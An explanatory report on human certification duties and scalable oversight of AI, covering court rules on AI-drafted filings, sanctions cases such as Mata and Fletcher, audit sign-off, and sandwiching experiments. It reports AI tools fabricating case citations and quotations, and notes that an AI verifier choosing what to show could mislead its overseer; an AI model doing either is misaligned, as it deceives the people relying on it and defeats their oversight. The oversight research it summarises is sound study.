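# Non-delegable human certification duties and scalable oversight of AI

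## Human certification duties and scalable oversight: the basic ideas

A certification duty is a legal or professional rule that a named person must vouch for a piece of work, usually by signing it. Lawyers sign court filings under such rules, and audit partners, engineers and clinicians have similar duties. Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, often by using AI to help. Both are relevant when one AI drafts a document, a second AI checks it, and a person must then certify that it was checked properly.

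A California lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, worked in almost exactly this way on an appeal in an employment dispute. According to the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, he drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI systems to check for errors. He did not read the final versions before filing them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court imposed a $10,000 sanction but declined to award the other side its attorney fees, the *ABA Journal* reported, because the opposing lawyers had not warned the court about the fabrications and seem to have learned of them only from the court's own order.

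AI tools have improved since then, but the court's rule would stay the same even if they became perfect. Under that rule, no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". With a flawless AI checker, the brief would have had no bad citations, but the attorney who signed it without personally checking them would still have broken the rule, although a court would seldom have had reason to find out.

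### What "non-delegable" can mean

Lawyers often call duties like this one non-delegable, meaning that the person who holds the duty cannot transfer it. The term may apply to the liability, the final judgment or the checking itself, and professional writing tends not to distinguish among them. For instance, the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists competence, supervision and candor to the court as nondelegable duties. But a duty of supervision makes sense only if somebody else is doing the work, so the term cannot mean there that the lawyer must do everything alone.

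A second court case illustrates the difference. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla dealt with a New York lawyer who, by his own account, put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never fully checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Suppose instead that all 60 citations were sound, and an AI verifier (an AI system that checks work) correctly reported this. May the lawyer rely on that report and sign the brief?

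If a rule makes only the liability non-delegable, the signer may hand all the checking to AI. Similarly, a building owner who is liable for the safety of a lift can hire an inspection firm, but still pays if the lift falls, however good the firm's reputation was. Because the signer pays for missed errors, the rule gives them a financial reason to buy a good check, but no reason to care whether a person or a machine performs it. A signer can remain responsible even if they had little chance to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who received a filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its false authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had violated professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

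The answer is different under a rule that makes the final judgment non-delegable. Other people and machines may gather, test and sort the evidence, but the signer has to decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scans images of the head for bleeding. The tool does much of the looking, highlighting suspect regions and attaching a probability, but a radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags, interprets the images and makes the decision. Our imaginary lawyer could likewise use the verifier's report as evidence, provided the lawyer weighed it and did not simply pass it on.

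A non-delegable certification duty prohibits accepting an AI's output without a human decision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that audit patient records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent reports its confidence, and the hospital's policy uses this to accept some audits automatically and send the rest to a clinician. Under a liability rule, a hospital could use that policy and be liable for any errors. If a clinician's final judgment were non-delegable, the hospital could not use it, because a clinician would have to decide every audit, including those where the agent was confident and right.

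The strictest kind of rule makes the checking itself non-delegable, and the *Noland* court stated the rule this way. Under such a rule, the lawyer must read all 60 cases even if the verifier reports no problems. AI can add a further check, which may well be worth having, but it does not reduce how much the signer must read.

This kind of rule can be more or less strict, depending on who may do the checking. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit once proposed that anyone who used generative AI in a filing should certify that a human had checked the text for accuracy. That human could be a junior colleague, whereas the *Noland* wording names the responsible attorney. A rule can therefore bar delegation to machines while allowing it among people, and drafters should make clear whether they mean to bar both. Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*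 (2026) that the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal after public comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy.

Relying on a colleague's check can fail too. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports a case in which the judge faulted two lawyers who had not read the documents that carried their signatures and a third who had read them without checking the citations.

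### Why supervision gets harder, and how AI might help

Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. Its owner cannot inspect every corner after every pass, and so must use a limited "oversight budget" well. The paper suggests combining a few accurate but laborious evaluations with frequent use of a quicker proxy, such as whether any dirt is visible from the door. The robot would receive its true score on only a small fraction of its work, and would have to learn which proxies predict that score and when they stop doing so.

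In that version, human attention is scarce. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than its overseers at most of the skills a task requires. Under this definition, human ability is scarce too. A firm willing to pay can handle a large volume of easy work by hiring more reviewers, but this does little for work that none of them understands.

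Later work mostly considers both the amount of AI work to be reviewed and the difficulty of judging it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what AI systems do. Its examples include summaries of whole books and complex computer code. For AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points to systems that act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers an intermediate case, in which several experts each understand part of the work but none can verify the whole.

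Researchers hope that an AI that may itself be wrong can still help a weaker human judge, because recognising an error is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not search a thousand-page record in an afternoon can still read the one line that contradicts a claim once an AI has pointed to it, without having to trust the AI about what the line says. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides or splitting a hard task into pieces that a person can judge. Bowman and colleagues describe the general aim as getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. The obvious worry is that an AI that chooses what to show a person can also mislead them by its choice.

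Testing an oversight method requires someone who knows the right answers, and in the cases that matter most nobody does. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is already better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the oversight method being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts judge the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision.

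As an example, Cotra asked whether a group of people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical journals. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much that is out of date or was never true. If the group succeeded, and experts confirmed it afterwards, there would be some reason to trust the same method where no expert is available.

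Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects they knew little about. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it through. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

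These results are encouraging but limited. The study used an answer key in place of experts, and each task had only five participants. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had done far better unaided than the others, and better than the model. That makes sense for a test of non-experts, but a professional signer is supposed to resemble the people they excluded. The timed reading task is closer to the signer's usual position of knowing the subject but lacking time. As AI work gets harder, though, the signer becomes more like the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment, and outside an experiment no experts check the result at the end.

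Much of scalable oversight also differs from certification in that it concerns training, where human verdicts shape the model's later behaviour and an occasional wrong one may do little harm, whereas a signer vouches for one particular document. Some newer work, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), deals with supervising systems while they are in use. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output. A regulator who based a signature rule on these methods would be among the first to rely on them in practice.

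### Two questions for anyone who signs

A duty to certify personally could help AI-assisted oversight, because a person who will answer for the errors has a reason to look for them and to insist on tools that find them. It could also hinder oversight if the signer must do all the checking by hand, since reading speed would then limit how much anyone can certify, however good the AI verifier becomes. If the volume of work grows anyway, people may go on signing after they have stopped checking. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Whether the duty helps more than it hinders probably depends a good deal on which of the three things the rule makes non-delegable.

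The other question is what checking is enough when AI drafts the work. The drafter's accuracy does not settle it. Chatrath and colleagues compared two AI agents that got 72.8% and 72.5% of their clinical audits right when working alone, practically a tie. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. What matters is how well the wrong answers can be told apart from the right ones, so that the human hours go where the errors are. (A target of 76% is also very low for anything that a person has to sign.)

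Judging how well a checker works takes at least two numbers. The catch rate, which technical papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, of which 10 are false, and an AI verifier flags 8 of the false ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Its catch rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Neither number is enough alone, since a checker that flagged every citation would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

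Even a modest false alarm rate can make checking tedious. The signer of this brief has 17 flags to follow up, and 9 of them are false alarms. The two errors the verifier missed are among the 83 citations it passed. If the signer checks only the flagged citations, the signer and verifier together can't catch more than the 80% of errors the verifier caught. To catch more, the signer has to carefully check some of the citations the verifier passed.

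Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of a warning when other evidence shows it to be wrong, gets in the way of that. Relying on a tool may be sensible if it has a good record on similar work. It becomes a bias when the signer has contrary evidence and defers to the tool anyway. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer defended a false citation by pointing to a search result for a federal case from Washington, D.C., although the issue was one of New York state law. Failla thought that mismatch alone should give any reasonable lawyer pause. A signer with automation bias would notice the mismatch, see that the verifier had raised no flag, and move on to the next citation.

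## What a lawyer's signature on a court filing certifies

In US federal trial courts, a lawyer's duty to certify court papers comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers nearly everything a lawyer files in a civil case except discovery papers, which fall under the similar Rule 26(g). Arguments about AI in court filings are often about whether Rule 11 already deals with the problem.

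### Rule 11 step by step

At least one lawyer in the case must sign, in their own name, every pleading, written motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

A lawyer certifies a paper by presenting it to the court, whether by signing, filing, submitting or "later advocating" it, and does not have to write a separate certificate. Suppose a lawyer files a brief in January, learns in March that one of the cases it cites does not exist, and relies on the same passage at a hearing in April. The lawyer certifies the brief again at the hearing, now knowing that it is wrong, even if the original certification was made in good faith.

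By presenting a paper, the lawyer certifies four things:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments have support in existing law, or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after more investigation, if the lawyer marks them as claims of that kind.
- Its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence, or reasonably reflect a lack of information.

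The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and does not guarantee that any of it is true. The amount and kind of checking that a reasonable inquiry requires varies from case to case. A lawyer who checked carefully and still made a mistake has not broken the rule. Federal courts have disagreed about whether a lawyer who checked nothing but happened to be right has broken it.

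The rule leaves out some things that a reader might expect to find. Under the 1983 version, signers certified that they had read the paper. The current version, from 1993, lacks those words, although it is hard to imagine a reasonable inquiry in which nobody reads the brief. (Colorado's state rule, which the trial lawyer Baskerville quotes in *Rule 11 Is enough*, still has them.)

Rule 11 also has no separate provision for quotations or citations. A false quotation is an error of commission, a mistake present in the text, so a checker can compare it with a source. It violates Rule 11 most clearly when the argument depends on it. If a lawyer attaches an invented quotation to a correct statement of law, existing law still supports the argument, and a judge may find it easier to rely on another duty, such as honesty toward the court.

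The signer also does not expressly certify that the filing is complete. If a brief omits a controlling case, nothing in the text points a checker to the omission. Professional conduct rules require lawyers to disclose controlling authority that is directly against them, but this duty is not among the four certifications.

A judge can punish a violation only after giving the lawyer notice and a chance to respond. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it, which gives the lawyer time to withdraw the challenged paper. A judge who acts without a motion must order the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why there should be no sanction. The penalty must be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer and others in the same position. The judge can sanction any lawyer, law firm or party responsible for the violation, but cannot fine a client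 who has a lawyer for bad legal arguments.

### From a personal duty to a shared liability

The original 1938 rule also had lawyers certify that there were good grounds for what they filed, but judges seldom punished anyone under it, partly because they looked for bad faith. In 1983 the rule's drafters added the duty of reasonable inquiry and made sanctions mandatory. The advisory committee wrote that how much inquiry is reasonable may depend on factors such as how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper took a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer depended on "forwarding counsel" (a lawyer who passes a case to another) or some other member of the bar. The committee told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer filed.

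A signer may therefore rely on another lawyer to some extent, but the Supreme Court limited this in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A lawyer had signed papers in a copyright suit that included a baseless accusation of forgery, and the trial judge sanctioned his law firm. The Court held, with one dissent, that judges could sanction only the individual who signed. Justice Scalia wrote that the rule was meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A signer could not rely on a trusted subordinate or a partner to determine that the paper was sound. By signing, the lawyer represented that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

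*Pavelic* therefore made the final judgment non-delegable, but probably not the checking. Junior lawyers may still look up the cases, as the 1983 note assumed they would, but the signer has to see enough of the results to judge them.

For a few years, liability under the rule was just as personal, so a firm could benefit from a careless filing while only the lawyer who signed it faced a sanction. Since the 1993 amendments, a firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees, barring exceptional circumstances. The same amendments made sanctions discretionary and introduced the 21-day waiting period. The committee still called the signer's responsibility to the court nondelegable and expected judges to usually punish the signer.

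Since 1993, more people have been liable for a bad filing, but the signer still has to make the judgment. This combination seems sensible for AI drafting, because a firm that shares the penalty has a reason to set up a proper checking system, which a hurried lawyer can't easily do alone.

### Mata and Fletcher

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely reported case of AI fabrications in a US federal court. A New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and it made up at least six cases. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies, the lawyers supplied opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held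 that a fake opinion is not "existing law" under Rule 11. LoDuca had trusted a longtime colleague, which is the kind of reliance *Pavelic* had ruled out.

The made-up cases in *Mata* were easy to expose because anyone who looked for them found nothing. By 2026 the typical fabrication was harder to spot. Elrod observed in *Fletcher v. Experian* that fabrications were now often false quotations attributed to real cases.

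The *Fletcher* suit was about a car loan that someone had taken out in another man's name. The trial judge found that the man's lawyer had barely investigated before suing, and ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the defendants' legal fees, partly under Rule 11. They appealed, and in January 2026 the Fifth Circuit set the award aside, partly because the lawyer should have had a better chance to defend his investigation. Their reply brief in that appeal contained many fabrications. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer who signed it.

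The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations. The brief attributed 15 of them to nine real court decisions and one to an opponent's brief. A checker that only confirmed each case existed would have passed them all. Many sounded plausible, such as a line attributed to the Supreme Court that sanctions "must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices".

The judges listed five other misstatements, which would have taken different kinds of checking to find. The brief described one decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had affirmed the award. It cited three decisions for propositions that the judges could not find in them. It also asserted that nobody had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion, although the lender had served one at least 21 days before filing it. The evidence of this last error was in the record of the lawsuit, so reading every cited case would not have exposed it.

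When the court ordered her to explain, Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She then named six legal databases. The judges looked through the case summaries on the free ones and found none of the false quotations. The other two were generative AI products. When asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to help organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She did not describe any steps to verify the brief's factual assertions, and the court concluded that she had taken none. It also thought she had probably used AI to write her response to its order.

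The court ordered Hersh to pay $2,500, and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In 2025 a judge in another case had already found that she acted recklessly and warned her that similar conduct would likely bring a fine. In that case Hersh, as her firm's managing attorney, had sworn that the firm was taking steps to reinforce diligence and candour.

Rule 11 governs trial courts, so the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher* relied instead on an appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. It cited Rule 11's 1993 committee note only for comparison, including the idea that litigants must "stop-and-think" before making a contention. The signer's practical duty was much the same, because Hersh had to check the brief and could not blame the tool for what she had failed to check.

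### How severely courts punish a missed check

*When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares two other federal appeals court decisions that reached very different results within days of each other in spring 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed defence lawyer filed briefs that contained several fabricated quotations and misstated the Sixth Circuit's own precedents. The court took away his fees, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit found fewer false citations in an immigration appeal and only admonished the lawyer.

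The two courts may not disagree about much, though Bobb presents this as a divergence, because the facts of the cases were so different. The errors in *Farris* delayed a criminal appeal for a client who could not afford a lawyer, and public money was paying for the work. The errors in *Dec* were in the section on the standard of review and did not affect the outcome, and the lawyer accepted responsibility. Neither court required bad faith, so a lawyer can face sanctions for carelessness alone.

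In *Farris* and *Dec*, the penalty depended mainly on the harm done, while in *Fletcher* it depended a good deal on what the lawyer said afterwards. None of the three courts set the penalty by how much checking the lawyer had skipped, so the penalties are a rather weak guide to how much checking is enough.

Fines of this size are also small compared with the cost of checking. If a brief has 60 citations and a lawyer spends ten minutes on each, checking them takes ten hours, or $3,000 at $300 an hour. That is more than Hersh had to pay, and most careless lawyers will not be caught every time. A lawyer who thought only about the fine would have little reason to check. Most of the deterrence presumably comes from public embarrassment, possible suspension and lost clients.

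### Who must check, and what

Rule 11 does not specify who must look up a citation, but California's courts have. *Noland* requires the responsible attorney to read every authority cited. In July 2026, a panel of the California Court of Appeal applied that rule to a lawyer who had intended to have someone who was not a lawyer check the citations.

Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) describes *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, in which a lawyer used AI to add material to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify it. She thought he had already verified it, and nobody checked. The court held that relying on the paralegal would have been inappropriate even if she had verified the material. It ordered the lawyer to pay $1,500.

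It is less clear how much he should have read himself. The court described his duty as personal review of "the principal legal authority on which his argument relied", which sounds narrower than *Noland*'s rule about every citation. It also noted that he never planned to have another lawyer review the cases, which may suggest that a colleague's review would have counted in his favor. A California lawyer who wants to be safe should follow *Noland* and read every authority cited.

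In *Del Biaggio*, the AI supplied quotations stating exactly the point the lawyer wanted, one of them supposedly from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. He had researched the same question in the trial court and found nothing like them, and the judges thought this should have made him suspicious. A lawyer is well placed to notice such a warning sign, whereas a paralegal checking citations from a list may not know what earlier searches failed to find.

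Several other courts have written rules specifically for AI. The Fifth Circuit's abandoned proposal covered all AI-generated text, including legal analysis, but would have required only that "a human" review and approve it. Several of the comments the court published (Fifth Circuit, 2024) were about the phrase "a human". Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, thought the reviewer should be an attorney admitted to the court or someone that attorney directly supervised. Lawyers at the firm Carlton Fields wanted the reviewer to be the lead lawyer who signed the document.

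The Tenth Circuit, in Denver, has become the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Its judges had already seen AI misused in appeals. In one, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit decision to support an argument she had already made, then cited seven nonexistent cases, according to The Denver Gazette (2026). In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the court ruled against a woman who had no lawyer and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing her appeal.

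The court approved the rule on November 20, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI, but must certify that a human has checked the filing. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on Reuters, the filer must confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The filer must also confirm that the record supports the factual claims and that the filing has no improper purpose. These last two requirements closely resemble Rule 11, so the rule extends to appeals much of what lawyers already certify in trial courts.

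The court may penalize the signing lawyer, the client or both. Besides imposing fines, discipline and payment of the other side's costs, it can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived, or dismiss the appeal. A client may therefore lose an argument because the lawyer failed to check something.

*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires more people to sign. Nina Wang is a federal trial judge in Colorado. Her court had sanctioned two lawyers under Rule 11 that summer over a brief with "nearly thirty defective citations", as the National Law Review reported in *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations* (2025). Every filing in her cases must contain a certificate about AI, even if nobody used it, and everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. They certify that "the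 filer or another human" personally reviewed any language drafted by AI, and that all the cited authorities exist. A paralegal's review would apparently satisfy this wording. One of Wang's sample certificates is stricter than the order, because in it the lawyers state that "counsel of record" manually reviewed all the authorities.

Other courts have used still different wording. The table compares the main versions.

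| Rule | Who must check | What they must check | Could software do the whole check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Nobody named, but the presenting lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry | Legal and factual contentions | Unsettled, but the signer must still exercise judgment |
| California (*Noland*, *Del Biaggio*) | The responsible lawyer | Cited authorities | No |
| Fifth Circuit proposal, dropped in 2024 | "A human" | All AI-generated text | No |
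| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | A human | Existence of authorities, quotations, and support for the arguments | No |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | The filer or another human | AI-drafted language, and existence of authorities | No |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | A person responsible for the document | Anything AI produced or modified | No |
| Connecticut state courts | The lawyer or self-represented filer | Citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI | Probably not, since filers must verify "independently" |
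| Shawnee County, Kansas | No particular person named in the checking clause | AI-generated content | Doubtful |

The wording of the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* excludes an outside checker who has no responsibility for the document, but could include a junior lawyer who worked on it. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's rule also covers evidence produced by AI, and that a party can lose the case over a violation.

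Most of these rules say little about how to check. An exception is the Shawnee County courts' *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which calls for print reporters, traditional legal databases "or other reliable means". A very accurate AI verifier might one day qualify, but the rule also warns against trusting AI systems without human verification.

Even where a rule requires a human, it may be unclear what the human has to do. A program could fetch the official text of each cited case, compare every quotation with it word by word, and show the lawyer any differences. If the lawyer reads that list, a court could reasonably find that a human checked the quotations, because the lawyer looked at the comparison, or that no human did, because the lawyer never opened the cases with no reported differences. Comparing quotations is the part of the Tenth Circuit's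 check that needs the least legal judgment. Deciding whether a case supports an argument needs much more, yet the rule requires a human in the same way for both. Drafters could avoid this uncertainty by stating which steps a person must perform and which a person may supervise.

### Do special certificates for AI add anything?

Many lawyers, including many who commented on the Fifth Circuit proposal, think existing rules are enough. One commenter, Brian King of New Orleans, pointed out that a lazy lawyer could copy bad material from the internet long before AI. The Texas Lawbook published another objection, that a certificate could lead to satellite litigation, in which the parties argue about the certificate instead of the case.

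Baskerville, who often uses AI in his own practice, objects mainly to orders from Colorado state judges that require lawyers to mark the exact pages and lines AI wrote. He starts with an AI draft, then deletes, rewrites and adds to it until he can't tell which lines AI wrote. Trying to identify them costs the client money and might reveal legal strategy or confidential material. Courts never asked him to label the sentences an associate had drafted, because his signature covered them all. He also points out that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 bases lawyers' duties when using AI on existing professional rules.

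Baskerville's case against line-by-line labels is convincing, because a judge needs to know whether a sentence is true and a label shows only where it came from. The argument is much weaker against a certificate that someone checked the citations, and Baskerville himself describes Judge Wang's order as less burdensome. The comparison with an associate is also limited, because an associate is a member of the bar with a licence to lose. The 1983 committee note expressly allows some reliance on other members of the bar but does not mention software.

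InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, justified a new rule to Reuters by explaining that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly. Similar experience led a federal trial court in eastern Texas to extend its AI verification rule from people without lawyers to everyone, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. A separate certificate can reach people who have never heard of Rule 11, and it makes some violations easier to prove. Whether an inquiry was reasonable may be open to dispute, but a lawyer's certificate that a person read every case is false if nobody did.

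Some lawyers have objected that courts lack the power to demand such certificates. One litigant argued that an order that appears to be Judge Wang's invaded confidential work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. The court rejected the argument, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted that court rules routinely require certifications.

A more serious problem is that certificates can leave out much of what makes legal work good. Gary Sasso, then president of Carlton Fields, complained in the Fifth Circuit comments that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write a brief, have a first-year associate check that its cases existed and said what the brief claimed, and truthfully sign the certificate, even though nobody had looked for better arguments or adverse cases. Sasso's claim that AI "cannot think" looks less plausible now, but his point about omissions does not depend on it. A person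 checking citations works through the cases in the brief, and so will usually miss relevant cases it omits.

A court can also require a certificate that doesn't mention AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, and Professor Maura Grossman suggested that the Fifth Circuit have every filer certify that all citations and legal analysis had "been reviewed for accuracy". This wording would simplify a case like *Fletcher*, where the judges put considerable effort into working out how much of the brief AI had written. They would only have needed to ask whether anyone had reviewed it. But the wording also omits "by a human", so read literally, it would let an AI verifier do the review, subject to whatever other rules require of the signer. A court that wants human review in every case would have to put those words back.

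A short certificate of this kind seems worthwhile for appeals and for people without lawyers, where Rule 11 does not apply or is little known. It probably adds less in federal trial courts. No argument on either side is based on comparing error rates in courts with and without certificates, which would be the best evidence. Some rules may also need revision soon. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) justified its order by the unreliability of AI platforms "in their current state", a reason that weakens as the tools improve. A rule based on the signer's responsibility to the court would not need revision on that account.

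### England's approach

England has relied mainly on lawyers' existing professional duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had filed material with 45 citations, 18 of them to nonexistent cases. The solicitor had relied, without checking, on research his client had done using AI.

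The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also warned heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms that they must take practical steps to ensure their colleagues comply. The American rule that firms share liability gives managers a financial reason to do this, whereas under *Ayinde* it is part of their professional responsibility.

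The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, consulted in 2026 on whether to go further. In its interim proposals, it saw no need for a special AI declaration for legal arguments if a named lawyer took professional responsibility. For witness statements prepared for trial, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated or altered the evidence. The distinction makes sense because a lawyer can check a legal argument against published law but has no such source for a witness's memory. If AI has reworded a statement, even a careful lawyer may be unable to tell what the witness would have said.

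### Are fabricated citations becoming rarer?

When the Fifth Circuit decided *Fletcher* in February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The opinion cited a database of court orders about AI-fabricated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database then contained 239 cases involving US lawyers, not counting people who represented themselves.

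*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that by November Charlotin had found a worldwide decrease in cases of fabricated citations during 2026. He attributed the decrease to greater awareness of the problem and better language models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the *Fletcher* figure, which was a running total that could only rise and covered only American lawyers. Charlotin's later finding is the better guide to the general trend because it concerns new cases worldwide and draws on most of another year of data.

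Errors may not have fallen as much as recorded cases, though. The database can include a fabrication only after someone has noticed it and a court has written about it. If false quotations from real cases are replacing invented cases, more errors may go unnoticed. Judges may also stop writing opinions about something that no longer surprises them. The decline probably reflects real improvement, since both of Charlotin's explanations are plausible, but his count leaves out any false quotations in briefs that nobody has checked.

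## What an audit partner's signature certifies

A lawyer with enough time can read every case in a brief, but nobody can personally check every transaction of a large company, so auditors have long had rules about how far a signer may rely on other people. An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements that ends in a published opinion on them. The senior accountant in charge is called the engagement partner. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has a similar role in the UK.

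A UK partner signs the audit report in their own name, on behalf of the firm. A US report carries only the firm's signature, and the firm names the partner in a separate public filing. The partner's duties are much the same in both countries. Studies disagree about whether a personal signature improves audits.

### What the opinion claims

In a clean US opinion, the auditor states that the financial statements fairly present the company's finances, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor must first obtain reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) explains that this assurance is high but not absolute, because of the nature of audit evidence and of fraud.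 Managers can forge documents or agree on a false story. Some figures, such as the share of customers who will never pay, are estimates that nobody can verify yet.

An auditor who does the work properly can miss a well-hidden fraud without breaking the standards, but doing too little work breaks them even if the accounts turn out to be right. US inspectors regularly criticise audits for insufficient evidence without finding anything wrong in the company's figures. Federal courts have disagreed on whether a lawyer who investigates too little violates Rule 11 if the filing turns out to be well founded.

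The limited claim also makes delegation possible. A retailer may record millions of sales a year, and its auditors test a sample of them, along with the company's controls. Junior staff visit warehouses to count stock, and an actuary may examine the pension estimates. A partner who did all this alone would take years and would probably do the actuary's part badly. The standards that the PCAOB replaced in 2024 already assumed that partners would assign tasks to staff and use "seasoned judgment" about how closely to supervise each person.

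### The chain of review

Suppose a team is auditing a software company's revenue. A junior auditor compares a sample of recorded sales with the contracts and payments, and writes up the results. A manager reads the write-up, checks that the results support the conclusion, and sends back questions. The engagement partner concentrates on the hard issues, such as whether the company may record all the income from a three-year contract in the first year.

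An experienced auditor from outside the team, called the engagement quality reviewer, then examines the team's most important judgments. The reviewer usually works at the same firm. They question the partner and read selected documents, but do not repeat the audit. In the US, the firm can't let a client use the audit report until the reviewer approves. UK rules require such a review for listed companies and some others, and the partner may not date the report until the reviewer has finished.

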